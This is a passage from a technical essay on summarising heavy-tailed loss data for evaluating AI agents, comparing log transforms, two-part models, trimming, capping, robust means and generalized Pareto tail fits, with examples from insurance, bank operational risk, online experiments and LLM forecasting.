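| $0.01 | $0.001 | $0.001 |
| $1 | $0.05 | $0.06 |
| $100 | $1.13 | $1.32 |
| $10,000 | $2.70 | $4.59 |
| True expected loss per task | $3 | $11 |

When c is small, the gap between zero and any failure is so large after the transformation that differences among failures barely matter, and the calculation amounts to counting failures. As c becomes very large, ln(x + c) is almost a straight line over most of the losses, and the result approaches the mean. The choice of c can also reverse a comparison between agents. Compared with the agent with α = 1.5, which fails on 1% of tasks, a second agent with α = 1.1 that fails on 0.8% looks 17% safer with c = $1 and 36% more harmful with c = $10,000. The second agent's true expected loss is $8.80 per task, nearly three times the first agent's.

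Chen and Roth (2022), in *Logs with zeros?*, prove a general version of this for treatment effects. If a treatment changes the share of zeros, its average effect on ln(1 + Y) can take any size, depending on the units of Y. Suppose a safeguard halves the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% and leaves severity unchanged. At α = 1.5, the average of ln(1 + loss) falls by 0.026 if the losses are in dollars and by 0.049 if they are in cents. Analysts often read such differences as percentages, so they would report a reduction of 3% or 5% when the safeguard has halved the expected loss. Chen and Roth also replicated papers from the *American Economic Review* that used the inverse hyperbolic sine, a similar function that is defined at zero. In half of them, multiplying the outcome by 100 changed the estimated effect by more than its original size. As one remedy, they suggest expressing the change in the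 ordinary mean as a percentage of the baseline mean, which here gives the correct 50%.

Smearing would remove the effect of c from a single average by restoring the sample mean, but c still affects the results of a regression. Mullahy and Norton (2022), in *Why Transform Y?*, analysed the medical spending of 133,659 American adults under 65, about a quarter of whom spent nothing in the year. An ordinary regression estimated that women spent $644 more than men with similar characteristics. Regressions of ln(y + c) with smearing gave a difference of $2,231 with c = 100, $15,981 with c = 1 and about $130 million with c equal to one millionth. The true difference is unknown, but average spending was $3,632, so the last two figures can't be right.

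The usual alternative is a two-part model, which estimates the probability of failure and the average severity of failures separately, then multiplies them. The first part uses all the tasks, for example in a logistic regression. The second uses only the failures, so it can take the logarithm of every loss without adding a constant. The model also separates a safeguard's effect on how often failures happen from its effect on how severe they are, while a single regression on ln(x + c) combines the two.

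Mullahy and Norton tested the alternatives on simulated data with 5%, 30% or 80% zeros. Regressions on ln(y + 1) were far off even with 5% zeros. In one such case, the estimated effect was 22,795 from the log regression and 1,508 from the two-part model. The simulated data came from a two-part process, which favours the two-part model. Ordinary regression and Poisson regression (which models the logarithm of the average and accepts zeros) had no such advantage, but their estimates were close to the two-part model's in every case.

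A two-part model can still go wrong in its second part, the estimate of severity. *Much Ado About Two* (Mullahy, 1998) describes circumstances in which the standard version, with one smearing factor for everyone, is inconsistent, meaning that its estimates don't approach the truth as data accumulate. Multiplying the plain failure rate by the plain average severity just gives the sample mean again, which is typically too low. Splitting the estimate is useful mainly because the evaluator can keep the failure rate, which the test measures well, and replace the average severity with a better estimate.

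### Ranks and severity grades

Ranking changes the data more drastically than taking logarithms, because it keeps only the order of the losses. The largest of 100 failures has the same rank whether it cost $10,000 or $10 million. The new release discussed earlier lowered the minimum loss to $70 but had a heavier tail. If an evaluator draws one failure at random from each release, the old release's failure costs more 61% of the time. The new release would therefore do better on a test based on ranks, even though its average failure costs more than two and a half times as much. A failure's rank also depends on the other losses in the pool, unless the evaluator fixes a reference list in advance, as Chen and Roth suggest.

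Severity grades from 1 to 5 also show only the order of severity, so comparing average harm depends on how much harm each grade stands for. Suppose every incident from system A has grade 3, while 80% of system B's incidents have grade 2 and 20% have grade 5. The average grade is 3 for A and 2.6 for B, so B looks safer. But if grade 1 is 1 unit of harm and each grade is ten times as bad as the one below, A averages 100 units and B averages 2,008.

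The choice of scale doesn't matter if B's share of incidents at or above each grade is at least as large as A's, because B's average will then be at least as high as A's on any scale that rises with severity. That condition doesn't hold here, since all of A's incidents are at grade 3 or above, compared with only 20% of B's. It doesn't hold with A and B swapped either, because only B has incidents at grade 5.

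When each grade represents roughly the same multiple of the harm in the grade below, the grades are in effect logarithms of harm. Their average corresponds to the geometric mean of harm, so by Jensen's inequality it understates expected harm in the same way. If each step is tenfold, B's average grade of 2.6 corresponds to about 40 units of harm, one-fiftieth of B's true average.

### Where transformations help

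Logarithms suit questions about ratios or typical size. Suppose α = 1.1 and a patch halves every loss, and an evaluator has 100 failures from before the patch and 100 from after. The average logarithm falls by 0.69 with a standard error of 0.13, so the improvement is clear. If the evaluator compared average losses in dollars instead, one large failure after the patch could easily hide the improvement.

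A transformation can also stabilise a regression, provided that the analyst checks whether the spread differs between groups and converts the results back to the original scale properly. It can also be an intermediate step that prepares data for another model, as taking logarithms is in the Hill estimator. Cirillo and Taleb use a logarithmic transformation to put bounded losses on an unbounded scale before fitting a tail. Statisticians apply a double arcsine to failure rates before pooling them, and Jones, Tong and colleagues take a double logarithm of a language model's elicitation probabilities before forecasting the largest.

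A drop of 0.69 in the average logarithm does not show that the patch halved the expected harm. The patch did halve it if every loss fell by half, including the largest. But a patch that halves the losses from the mildest 99% of failures and leaves the rest unchanged also lowers the average logarithm by 0.69, and the two patches would be hard to tell apart in a test with 100 failures. At α = 1.1, the worst 1% of failures account for 66% of the expected loss, so the second patch reduces the expected loss by only 17%.

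## Trimming, capping and robust averages

Unlike taking logarithms, which changes every loss, trimming and capping change only the largest ones and give a result already in dollars. Suppose again that five failures cost $100, $110, $130, $160 and $10,000, with a mean of $2,100. Trimming drops the most extreme observations before averaging, so without the $10,000 failure the mean is $125. Capping, or winsorizing, replaces those observations with a less extreme limit. With a limit of $160, the mean of all five is $132. Trimming from both ends until only the middle loss is left gives the median, $130.

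In a larger sample, the evaluator chooses what share to trim or cap. Zhao and Poudyal (2023), in *Credibility Theory Based on Winsorizing*, give general formulas for insurance claims. When only the worst k of n losses are affected, and x₁ to xₙ run from smallest to largest, the formulas become

trimmed mean = (x₁ + … + xₙ₋ₖ) / (n − k),

capped mean = (x₁ + … + xₙ₋ₖ + k·xₙ₋ₖ) / n.

The interquartile mean trims from both ends, dropping the lowest and highest quarters and averaging the middle half.

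Median-of-means keeps every loss. The evaluator randomly divides the losses into groups of equal size, takes the mean of each group, and reports the median of those means. One enormous loss can distort only the mean of its own group, and a few distorted means have little effect on the median.

Catoni's estimator reduces the influence of large losses gradually. The ordinary mean is the value θ at which the distances xᵢ − θ add up to zero. Catoni's estimator is the θ that solves

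Σ ψ(λ(xᵢ − θ)) = 0, where ψ(y) = ln(1 + y + y²/2) for y ≥ 0 and ψ(−y) = −ψ(y).

For small y, ψ(y) is nearly y, so ordinary losses have their usual influence. For large y, it grows only logarithmically. With λ = 1/1,000, a loss $100 above θ counts as about $100, and a loss $1 million above θ counts as about $13,000. The usual choice of λ is roughly √(2 ln(1/δ)/(nσ²)), where σ² is the variance and δ is the risk of error the evaluator will accept. If the variance is infinite, this gives λ = 0, and the estimator becomes the ordinary mean.

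### The bias in the agent-task example

For Pareto losses, the bias of trimming and capping follows from results already derived. The worst share q of failures accounts for q^(1 − 1/α) of the total. Removing it and dividing by the remaining share of failures gives

trimmed mean = true mean × (1 − q^(1 − 1/α)) / (1 − q).

Capping at the threshold h removes only the part of each loss above h. That excess averages h/(α − 1) and affects a share q of failures, so

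capped mean = true mean − qh/(α − 1).

These are the results per failure with unlimited data:

| Average | α = 1.5 | α = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Median | $159 | $188 |
| Interquartile mean | $167 | $204 |
| Worst 5% dropped | $199 | $276 |
| Worst 5% capped | $226 | $338 |
| Median-of-means, groups of ten | about $230 | about $350 |
| Worst 1% dropped | $238 | $380 |
| Worst 1% capped | $257 | $442 |
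| True mean | $300 | $1,100 |

All of these averages are too low, and the error is much larger for the more dangerous agent. After the worst 5% of failures are dropped, its average is only 1.4 times the other agent's, down from 3.7 times.

The choice of denominator matters more than the choice between trimming and capping. Each agent fails on only 1% of tasks, so an evaluator who drops the worst 1% of all tasks removes every failure and reports an expected loss of $0 for both agents.

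Zhao and Poudyal prefer capping because trimming discards all information from extreme losses, even when the losses are legitimate. They also prove that the capped mean is not subadditive, which means that the capped mean of a combined portfolio can exceed the sum of the capped means of its parts. Suppose each of two independent agents has a 4% chance of losing $1 million in a month. Capping the worst 5% of months gives an average loss of zero for each agent alone. Together, the agents have a 7.8% chance of at least one such loss, so the cap rises to $1 million and the capped mean is $78,400, close to the true mean of $80,000. A company that reported on its agents separately could therefore leave nearly all of this risk out of its figures.

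### Trimming less as data accumulate

A fixed 5% cut has the same bias however many failures the evaluator collects. Statisticians who defend robust averages usually have something else in mind, which is a cut that shrinks as the sample grows. If the evaluator always drops the worst five failures, that is 5% of 100 failures but only 0.05% of 10,000:

| Number of failures | Worst five dropped, α = 1.5 | Worst five dropped, α = 1.1 |
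|---|---|---|
| 100 | $199 | $276 |
| 10,000 | $276 | $549 |
| 1,000,000 | $295 | $737 |
| True mean | $300 | $1,100 |

The bias eventually vanishes, but at α = 1.1 the estimate is still a third below the expected loss after a million failures, which would take 100 million tasks to observe.

*A General Recipe for the Analysis of Randomized Multi-Armed Bandit Algorithms* (2023) presents a similar estimator with a rising dollar cutoff uₙ. It adds up the losses no larger than uₙ and divides by n, so larger losses count as zero. If the average of X^(1+ε) is at most B for some ε above zero, this lowers the expected estimate by at most B/uₙ^ε, because every loss X above uₙ satisfies X ≤ X^(1+ε)/uₙ^ε. The bound shrinks as uₙ rises.

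If losses follow a Pareto distribution with minimum m and tail index α > 1, counting every loss above a cutoff u as zero lowers the mean by exactly the true mean times (m/u)^(α − 1). Halving this shortfall requires raising the cutoff fourfold when α = 1.5 and 1,024-fold when α = 1.1.

Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), in *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions*, survey the theory and explain what robust averages gain. Suppose the variance σ² is finite and an evaluator wants the error to stay within some margin except with probability δ. Using only the variance, the best general guarantee for the ordinary mean is a margin of σ√(1/(nδ)). The argument for median-of-means has three steps:

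1. By Chebyshev's inequality, the mean of a group of b losses has at least a 75% chance of falling within 2σ/√b of the true mean.
2. The median of the group means can be further off than that only if at least half of the groups are.
3. With k independent groups, the chance of this is at most e^(−k/8).

Choosing k = 8 ln(1/δ) groups, rounded up, gives a margin of σ√(32 ln(1/δ)/n).

The gain from median-of-means depends on how small δ is. With δ at one in a million, the ordinary mean's margin is 1,000σ/√n and the median-of-means margin is 21σ/√n. With δ at 5%, the margins are 4.5σ/√n and 9.8σ/√n, so the ordinary mean has the better guarantee. By these formulas, median-of-means has the advantage only when δ is below about 0.6%. An evaluator may need that much confidence when making thousands of comparisons, but not when reporting an ordinary 95% interval.

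The number of groups also depends on δ, so the same data give one estimate at 95% confidence and another at 99.9%. Lugosi and Mendelson report that no estimator can avoid this dependence on the confidence level for all distributions if the only assumption is finite variance.

Neither agent in the example has a finite variance. In *Bandits with heavy tail* (2012), Bubeck, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi consider algorithms that choose repeatedly among options with uncertain rewards. Their truncated mean needs only a finite average of |X|^(1+ε), where ε can be less than 1. Lugosi and Mendelson give the corresponding guarantee for median-of-means, in which the margin shrinks in proportion to

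(ln(1/δ)/n)^(ε/(1+ε)).

They also show that no estimator can improve on this rate for every distribution that meets the assumption.

For Pareto losses, 1 + ε must be less than α, so the rate can approach, but not be faster than, n^(−(1 − 1/α)), the rate already given for the ordinary mean. Robust averages make very large errors less likely, but they don't reduce the amount of data needed when the tail is heavy.

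The constants in the error bounds are also large. With 100 failures, α = 1.1 and 95% confidence, the guaranteed margin for median-of-means is more than $11,000 on either side of a true mean of $1,100, whatever ε the evaluator uses. Actual errors would usually be far smaller, because the guarantee covers the worst distribution that satisfies the assumption. The theory also requires independent losses and a finite mean, but a test with 100 failures can't confirm that the mean is finite when α = 1.1. The evaluator also needs a value for B to set the truncated mean's cutoff.

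### When a biased cap is more accurate

Survey statisticians have a more practical defence of capping, which is that a biased estimate can be closer to the truth on average than an unbiased one. The usual measure is the mean squared error:

mean squared error = bias² + variance.

Lowering the cap increases the bias but reduces the variance, and in a small sample the variance may matter more. Kokic and Bell proposed choosing the cap that minimises the sum, as Wang and Burke (2019), in *Measuring Average Treatment Effect from Heavy-tailed Data*, explain. If the evaluator fixes the cap h before the test, setting the derivative to zero gives a simple rule:

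n × bias = h − capped mean.

The next table compares the best cap with a cap at the 5% threshold. The typical error is the square root of the mean squared error.

| | α = 1.5 | α = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Best cap, 100 failures | $3,600 | $53,900 |
| Typical error with the best cap | $50 | $587 |
| Typical error with the 5% cap | $76 | $762 |
| Best cap, 10,000 failures | $73,900 | $3.5 million |
| Typical error with the best cap | $12 | $388 |
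| Typical error with the 5% cap | $74 | $762 |

The uncapped mean does worst by this measure because its mean squared error is infinite. But the best cap is much higher than most analysts would choose. With 100 failures at α = 1.1, only about 9% of tests contain a loss above that cap. In the other 91%, the capped mean equals the ordinary mean, so it is just as likely as the ordinary mean to be too low. The cap reduces the mean squared error by eliminating occasional enormous overestimates. Because those overestimates would otherwise balance the usual underestimates, the capped mean is too low on average.

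Finding the best cap also requires knowing how heavy the tail is. An evaluator who knew that α was 1.1 could calculate the true mean directly, without a cap. Capping the weights in importance sampling, a method of testing for rare failures, similarly reduces variance but adds bias.

### Capping in online experiments

Wang and Burke had enough data to choose a cap by simulation. eBay, where they worked, tests changes to its website by showing them to a random group of customers and comparing that group's spending with everyone else's. In one sample, the top 1% of buyers spent between $1,250 and a couple of hundred thousand dollars each and accounted for 28% of the total. Fitting a Pareto law to the largest amounts gave a tail index between 1 and 2. Even with two million customers in each group, the experiment could only detect differences of about 7.5% or more in average spending, larger than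 most changes to the site could produce.

They checked whether capping was safe by running A/A tests, in which both groups receive the same treatment and any apparent difference is due to chance. At the 10% significance level, about 50 of 500 such tests should show a difference. The actual number was 79 when each group was capped at its own 99th percentile and 46 when both groups shared a single cap.

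The high percentiles of a heavy-tailed distribution vary a lot between samples. In one test, the two groups' caps were $1,069 and $947. A group with a higher cap keeps more of its largest purchases, which makes the capped means differ more than they should. The problem was smaller in groups of more than two million, but evaluators of AI agents will rarely have that many failures.

The cap that minimised the error rose with sample size, as in the agent-task example, and with the size of the true effect. This is because a larger effect often means more purchases in the tail, and capping them discards valid information. Wang and Burke eventually preferred Huber regression, which penalises large deviations in proportion to their size rather than the square of their size. It gave 93 false positives in 500 when fitted separately to each group, and 45 when a single regression was fitted to both.

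A/A tests check only for false alarms. They don't show whether a capped comparison would detect a change that made the largest losses worse.

### Forecasts with errors of 10^54

Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, had to summarise errors so large that the ordinary mean was useless. They tested two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, with 70 and 405 billion parameters, each with and without post-training (the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant). The models continued 100 simulated epidemics, in which infections grew exponentially and then declined after a public-health intervention. The score, known as CRPS, measures how far a whole forecast distribution lies from the outcome, so lower is better. These are the results for forecasts 210 days ahead:

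| Model | Mean | 10% trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B, raw | 26,000 | 3,100 | 190 |
| 70B, post-trained | 1.3 × 10^22 | 1.1 million | 230 |
| 405B, raw | 5.2 × 10^19 | 67,000 | 680 |
| 405B, post-trained | 3.9 × 10^54 | 3.6 × 10^16 | 23,000 |

For the smaller model, post-training raised the median error by only about 20%, even though it made the error at least ten times as large in 41% of the epidemics. The trimmed mean rose about 360-fold. Merrill and colleagues chose the trimmed mean as their main summary because it excluded the most absurd extrapolations but still reflected the damage in the upper tail. The two measures can also rank models differently. The raw 405B model has a larger median error than the post-trained 70B model, but a smaller trimmed mean.

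The trimmed mean worked here because the damage was common. If post-training had ruined only 3% of the forecasts, a 10% trimmed mean could have missed the damage too. Some of the trimmed values are also not meaningful. No simulated population had more than a million people, so an average error of 3.6 × 10^16 infections per day is as impossible as one of 10^54. A cap set at a physical limit excludes no possible outcome, and capping each forecast at the population size would have given a mean that readers could interpret. The models saw only unlabelled numbers and couldn't have known this limit, but the evaluators did.

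Merrill and colleagues tested for significance with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. For each epidemic, the test takes the difference between two models' errors. It then ranks the differences by size, ignoring their signs, and checks whether the positive or negative ones have higher ranks overall. The result doesn't depend on whether the analyst reports a mean, a trimmed mean or a median. The test can show that one model is consistently worse, but it doesn't measure how much worse.

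The rest of the study shows how a bounded score can have the same effect as a cap. In a benchmark based on a strategy game, 28 models forecast quantities such as a civilisation's treasury or territory. Merrill and colleagues scored the same forecasts with CRPS and with the Brier score, which measures only how well a forecast predicted whether the outcome would exceed a threshold, so the penalty for any miss is at most 1. More capable models did better on the Brier score (a rank correlation of +0.50 between capability and accuracy) but worse on CRPS (−0.51), because they more often forecast that growth would continue far beyond the point where it stopped.

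### The dispute over trimming bank losses

Banks set aside capital for operational losses such as fraud, accidents and natural disasters. Chernobai and Rachev (2006), in *Applying Robust Methods to Operational Risk Modeling*, proposed trimming these losses as part of the calculation. They used 233 losses of more than $1 million from external causes, taken from a public database of losses around the world from 1980 to 2002. Dropping the worst 5%, or 12 losses, reduced the mean from $103 million to $40 million but the median only from $12.9 million to $11.4 million. By these figures, the 12 losses made up about 64% of the total.

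They then fitted lognormal and Weibull distributions to the full and trimmed data and estimated a year's losses from each. With the Weibull, trimming reduced the expected shortfall of the worst 1% of years by 76%, from about $4.5 billion to $1.1 billion. The largest loss they removed was $6.4 billion.

Chernobai and Rachev address the objection that extreme losses shouldn't be discarded blindly, because they largely determine how much capital a bank needs. They reply that robust methods aim to describe the bulk of the data without distortion, not to discard extreme losses. They recommend using the trimmed results for the general tendency alongside the full results for a conservative view. The difference between the two also shows how much the extreme losses matter, which can help a bank decide whether to insure against them.

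This reply is a convincing defence of trimming as a diagnostic, and the 76% figure is a good example of its use. But the paper also says that robust methods can prevent banks from overestimating their capital needs, and that it may not always be reasonable for routine forecasts to include events that may occur once in 20 or 50 years. That stronger claim doesn't follow. The database has 12 such losses in 23 years, about one every two years. A single bank would suffer them much less often, but capital exists to cover the years when they happen. If the 12 are representative outliers, the full data don't overstate the risk merely by including them.

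The $4.5 billion figure could still be too high, because a fitted distribution can exaggerate the tail. The remedy would be to model the largest losses better, since removing them leaves less evidence about the tail.

### Correcting the trimmed estimate

El Methni and Stupfler (2017), in *Improved estimators of extreme Wang distortion risk measures for very heavy-tailed distributions*, estimate expected shortfall and related measures of extreme risk by trimming or capping the largest losses and then correcting for the resulting bias. In one of their examples, an analyst has 1,000 losses with α = 2 and averages the largest 100. Leaving out the largest loss makes the expected result 9% too low, and leaving out the largest ten makes it 24% too low. These percentages depend only on α and the shares of losses averaged and left out, so the analyst can estimate α and divide the trimmed average by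 the corresponding factor, which is 0.91 or 0.76 here.

The same correction works for the mean in the agent-task example. After dropping the worst 5% of failures at α = 1.5, the factor is 0.665, and $199 divided by 0.665 is $300. At α = 1.1, the factor is 0.251, and dividing $276 by 0.251 recovers the mean of $1,100.

This correction assumes the evaluator knows α. With 100 failures, a Hill estimate of α = 1.5 has a 95% interval of 1.21 to 1.79, which gives corrected means between about $258 and $467, even if the trimmed mean is exact. For an estimate of α = 1.1, the interval extends below 1, so the corrected mean could be anything from about $510 to infinity. The correction moves the uncertainty from the largest losses to the tail index, which is often an improvement because the tail index is easier to estimate.

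El Methni and Stupfler tested their method on simulated samples of 1,000. When the variance was barely finite, the corrected estimators had up to nearly 40% less mean squared error than the uncorrected one, with slightly more bias. For heavier tails, with α between about 1.33 and 2, they looked separately at samples whose largest loss was more than twice the risk measure being estimated, which made up about 6% of samples in one case. In these samples, the correction reduced the bias by more than half for one distribution and by up to 90% for another. In ordinary samples the results were mixed, and the uncorrected estimator did better on expected shortfall when the tail approached the Pareto law slowly.

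The method therefore protects against overestimates when a sample contains a huge loss. It helps less with the more common problem of a sample with no such loss. The simulations also didn't cover α = 1.1, which is outside their range.

### When trimming suits the question

Trimming protects an estimate against recording errors of any size, provided they are rarer than the share trimmed. It makes sense when nobody can check the extreme records and most of them are probably wrong. Otherwise, trimming can distort the estimate more than the errors would. In the earlier example, where one loss in 1,000 is recorded in cents, the errors raise the mean by about 10% on average. Dropping the worst 5% of losses to remove these errors would lower the mean by 34% at α = 1.5 and by 75% at α = 1.1.

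A trimmed mean or median also suits questions about typical performance. Since about 2021, researchers in reinforcement learning, where models learn by trial and error, have commonly recommended and used the interquartile mean to compare algorithms on benchmarks. They often have only a few training runs per task, so one exceptional score can largely determine an ordinary average. The interquartile mean is a poor measure of safety because it drops the worst quarter of scores. An agent that behaves catastrophically in one run out of five can therefore score the same as one that never does.

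Capped means are reasonable for comparing systems when a change affects all losses in similar proportion. For the earlier patch that halves every loss at α = 1.1, a fixed cap of $1,523 gives a capped mean of $338 before the patch and about $195 after it. With 100 failures from each period, the difference is roughly three standard errors, so the improvement would usually be clear. However, the capped mean falls by only 42%, while the actual reduction is 50%.

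Capping losses can reverse the comparison between two releases if the tail changes. In the earlier example, the new release has a lower minimum loss but a heavier tail, and the true mean loss rises from $300 to $770. If both releases' losses are capped at $737, which the worst 5% of the old release's failures exceed, the mean falls from $226 to $217 and the new release looks slightly safer. With a cap of $2,154, the mean rises from $257 to $273, still a small fraction of the true increase.

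## Fitting a model to the tail of observed losses

Trimming and capping limit the influence of the largest losses, whereas a tail model is a distribution fitted only to those losses. The analyst uses it to estimate how often even larger losses occur and how much they add to the average. This addresses the main weakness of the sample mean, which is that a typical test contains none of the failures that account for much of the expected loss.

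Analysts usually model the tail with the peaks-over-threshold method. They choose a high threshold u and model the excesses, which are the amounts by which the larger losses exceed u. They don't need to model the smaller losses, because a test contains enough of them for their ordinary average to be accurate.

### Why high excesses share a shape

The method rests on a theorem from the 1970s, due to Balkema and de Haan and to Pickands. For nearly all the continuous distributions that actuaries use, the excesses come closer to a generalized Pareto distribution as the threshold rises:

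P(X − u > y, given X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The scale σ sets the typical size of an excess, and the shape ξ sets how heavy the tail is. When ξ is positive, the tail follows a power law with ξ = 1/α. When ξ is zero, the excesses follow an exponential distribution, and when ξ is negative, losses have a maximum.

The heavy-tailed case has a short derivation. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, define a power-law tail by P(X > x) = L(x)/x^α, where L changes so slowly that L(tx)/L(x) approaches 1 for any fixed t as x grows. The chance that a loss above u is also above u(1 + s) is then

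P(X > u(1 + s)) / P(X > u) = (1 + s)^(−α) × L(u(1 + s))/L(u).

As u rises, the last factor approaches 1. Substituting y/u for s turns what remains into the generalized Pareto formula, with ξ = 1/α and σ = u/α. Any irregularity in the smaller losses was in L, so it drops out.

### Choosing the threshold

A threshold that is too low includes losses that don't yet follow the limiting shape, while one that is too high leaves few losses to fit. Cirillo and Taleb (2016), in *Expected shortfall estimation for apparently infinite-mean models of operational risk*, say that fitting the top 5% of losses seems to work well in risk management.

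An evaluator can check the choice of threshold by refitting at several thresholds. If the excesses over u follow a generalized Pareto distribution, those over a higher threshold u₂ follow one with the same ξ and a scale of σ + ξ(u₂ − u). So ξ should stay constant and σ should rise linearly with the threshold. In the agent-task example at α = 1.1, ξ is 0.909 at every threshold, and σ rises from $737 at the threshold for the worst 10% of failures to $5,981 at the threshold for the worst 1%.

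Real estimates are much noisier. With k losses above the threshold, the maximum-likelihood estimate of ξ has a standard error of about (1 + ξ)/√k. The top 5% of 100 failures is five losses, which at α = 1.1 gives a standard error of 0.85, nearly as large as ξ itself. (The Hill estimator is more precise because it assumes that σ equals ξu, as in an exact Pareto law.)

Cirillo and Taleb also describe the fit as quite robust to imprecise data, but its robustness depends on how many losses are above the threshold. Under the Hill formula, recording one of k losses at 100 times its true size raises the estimate of ξ by ln(100)/k. With 100 losses the increase is only 0.046, but at α = 1.1 it would double the estimated mean, from $1,100 to about $2,200.

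### Rebuilding the mean

The average excess is the area under the curve (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ), which comes to σ/(1 − ξ) when ξ is below 1. If a share p of the n losses exceeds u, then

mean = (sum of the losses up to u)/n + p × (u + σ/(1 − ξ)).

With the true parameters and a threshold at the worst 10% of failures, the formula gives the exact mean for both agents:

| | α = 1.5 | α = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
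| Shape ξ | 0.667 | 0.909 |
| Threshold u | $464 | $811 |
| Scale σ | $309 | $737 |
| Part of the mean from losses up to u | $161 | $208 |
| Part of the mean from losses above u | $139 | $892 |
| Mean loss per failure | $300 | $1,100 |

At α = 1.1, four fifths of the answer comes from the fitted tail, and the denominator 1 − ξ is only 0.09. Small errors in ξ therefore have large effects. These are the means for the same agent if the evaluator gets everything right except ξ:

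| Estimated ξ | Mean loss per failure |
|---|---|
| 0.70 | $535 |
| 0.80 | $658 |
| 0.90 | $1,026 |
| 0.95 | $1,764 |
| 0.99 | $7,663 |
| 1 or more | infinite |

Even the full million tasks are too few to estimate ξ well enough. The worst 10% of 10,000 failures is 1,000 losses, which gives a 95% interval for ξ of about 0.79 to 1.03. About one fit in 15 would give an infinite mean. Reliably distinguishing a ξ of 0.909 from 1 would take about 1,700 losses above the threshold, or 1.7 million tasks. At α = 1.5, 1,000 losses give an interval for ξ of 0.56 to 0.77. The corresponding means are about $280 to $340, which is precise enough for most purposes.

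At α = 1.1, a tail fit still has an advantage over the sample mean, which is too low in most tests. The fitted mean is about as likely to be too high as too low, because errors in ξ are roughly symmetric. But some fits give an absurd answer, an infinite mean. If an evaluator fitted all 100 failures from the smaller test, this would happen in roughly a third of fits at α = 1.1 and about 2% at α = 1.5.

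### Banks with infinite expected losses

Banks faced this problem with their operational losses. Under international capital rules, many banks used what *Understanding Operational Risk Capital Approximations* (2013) calls the loss distribution approach. It models a year's loss as the sum of a random number of independent losses from the same distribution.

In 2004, Moscadelli fitted generalized Pareto tails to 47,000 losses from 89 banks, divided into eight lines of business. Cirillo and Taleb report that the estimate of ξ was above 1 in six of the eight lines and reached 1.39. They count three of the estimates as significantly above 1, and Chen and Wang count two.

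Taken literally, an infinite mean implies that no premium or reserve can cover the expected loss. If one line of business has an infinite mean, so does the whole bank. *Infinite Mean Models and the LDA for Operational Risk* (Nešlehová, Embrechts and Chavez-Demoulin, 2006) examined what such fits imply for risk management. Cirillo and Taleb credit Nešlehová and her coauthors with naming the "one loss causes ruin" problem, in which a single loss can exceed a bank's minimum capital or even its entire value. Quantiles stay finite but grow quickly. At ξ = 1.39, the loss that one case in 1,000 exceeds is about 25 times the loss that one in 100 exceeds.

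Similar estimates exist in fields close to AI. Chen and Wang list tail indices of 0.6 to 0.7 for cyber losses, 0.65 for detected frauds in companies, and 1 or less for the largest cost overruns in information technology projects.

Diversification can also fail. Suppose ten operators, each facing one independent Pareto loss, agree to split the total equally. An operator's share can exceed a very large amount x in practice only if one of the ten losses exceeds 10x, because two enormous losses at once are far less likely than one. The probability is therefore about

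10 × P(X > 10x) = 10^(1 − α) × P(X > x).

If ten operators share losses equally, each operator's chance of a very large loss falls by 68% at α = 1.5 but by only 21% at α = 1.1, and at α = 0.7 it doubles. Each operator pays a tenth of any disaster but is exposed to ten times as many, and at α = 0.7 the tail is so heavy that a tenth of a disaster is often still ruinous.

The proof mentioned earlier that spreading risks makes matters worse applies to losses of every size if they are Pareto with α of 1 or less. Chen and Wang explain that the shared loss is at least as likely as the unshared one to exceed any given amount, so anyone who prefers smaller losses should refuse to share, whatever their attitude to risk. Versions of the result also hold for some kinds of dependent losses, but they all require the mean loss to be infinite, so the result doesn't apply to either agent in the agent-task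 example.

### Assuming a largest possible loss

Cirillo and Taleb reply that the mean only appears infinite. A bank can't lose more than its entire value, so its losses have an upper bound H and therefore a finite mean. But the observed losses are so far below H that they look the same as losses with no bound.

Their method stretches the bounded losses onto an unbounded scale, fits the tail there, and converts the result back. For a loss Y between a minimum L and the bound H, the stretched value, which they call the dual, is

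Z = L − H ln((H − Y)/(H − L)).

When Y is small compared with H, the logarithm is close to −(Y − L)/H and Z is almost equal to Y. As Y approaches H, Z goes to infinity. With L = $100 and H = $10 million, a $10,000 loss becomes $10,005, a $1 million loss becomes about $1.05 million and a $9 million loss becomes about $23 million. The analyst fits a generalized Pareto distribution to Z in the usual way. Solving the formula for Y gives the conversion back:

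Y = H − (H − L)e^(−(Z − L)/H).

To get the mean of Y, start from the area under the exceedance curve of Z. A small step dz on the stretched scale corresponds to a step of ((H − L)/H)e^(−(z − L)/H) dz in real money, so

mean of Y = L + ((H − L)/H) × ∫ P(Z > z) e^(−(z − L)/H) dz, with z running from L to infinity.

The exponential factor makes the integral finite for every ξ. Cirillo and Taleb call the result the shadow mean because the data alone don't reveal it. For losses whose dual follows a Pareto law from $100 upward, it depends on the bound as follows:

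| Largest possible loss | α = 1.5 | α = 1.1 | α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $296 | $675 | $1,490 |
| $10 million | $299 | $762 | $2,108 |
| $100 million | $300 | $832 | $2,887 |
| $1 billion | $300 | $887 | $3,868 |
| None | $300 | $1,100 | infinite |

The bound H has little effect on the mean at α = 1.5. At α = 0.9, raising H from $10 million to $1 billion increases the mean by 83%, so the evaluator needs to know H to within about a factor of ten. Even at α = 1.1, a bound of $1 billion lowers the expected loss by a fifth.

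Cirillo and Taleb applied the method to Moscadelli's estimates, assuming a bank worth 100 billion. For corporate finance, where the fitted mean was infinite, the expected shortfall of the worst 1% of losses came to about €191 million. Moscadelli had instead used the median of those losses, €19 million. Halving the bank's assumed worth to 50 billion lowered the expected shortfall by 13%, to €166 million.

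These figures are probably somewhat too low. For asset management, where ξ was 0.85, the ordinary formula without a bound gives an expected shortfall of €16.8 million. The published figures with bounds of 10, 50 and 100 billion are €11.7, €12.5 and €12.8 million. They should approach €16.8 million as the bound rises, but they approach about €15 million, apparently because the published formula applies the same adjustment to the threshold twice. Correcting this gives about €13.0, €13.9 and €14.2 million, and the effect of the bound remains modest.

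They also tested the method on simulated data with a known mean. They drew 1,000 losses from a Pareto distribution with α = 0.8, truncated to between 100 and 100 million. The true mean was 5,940, the sample mean was 3,516 and the shadow mean was 5,922.

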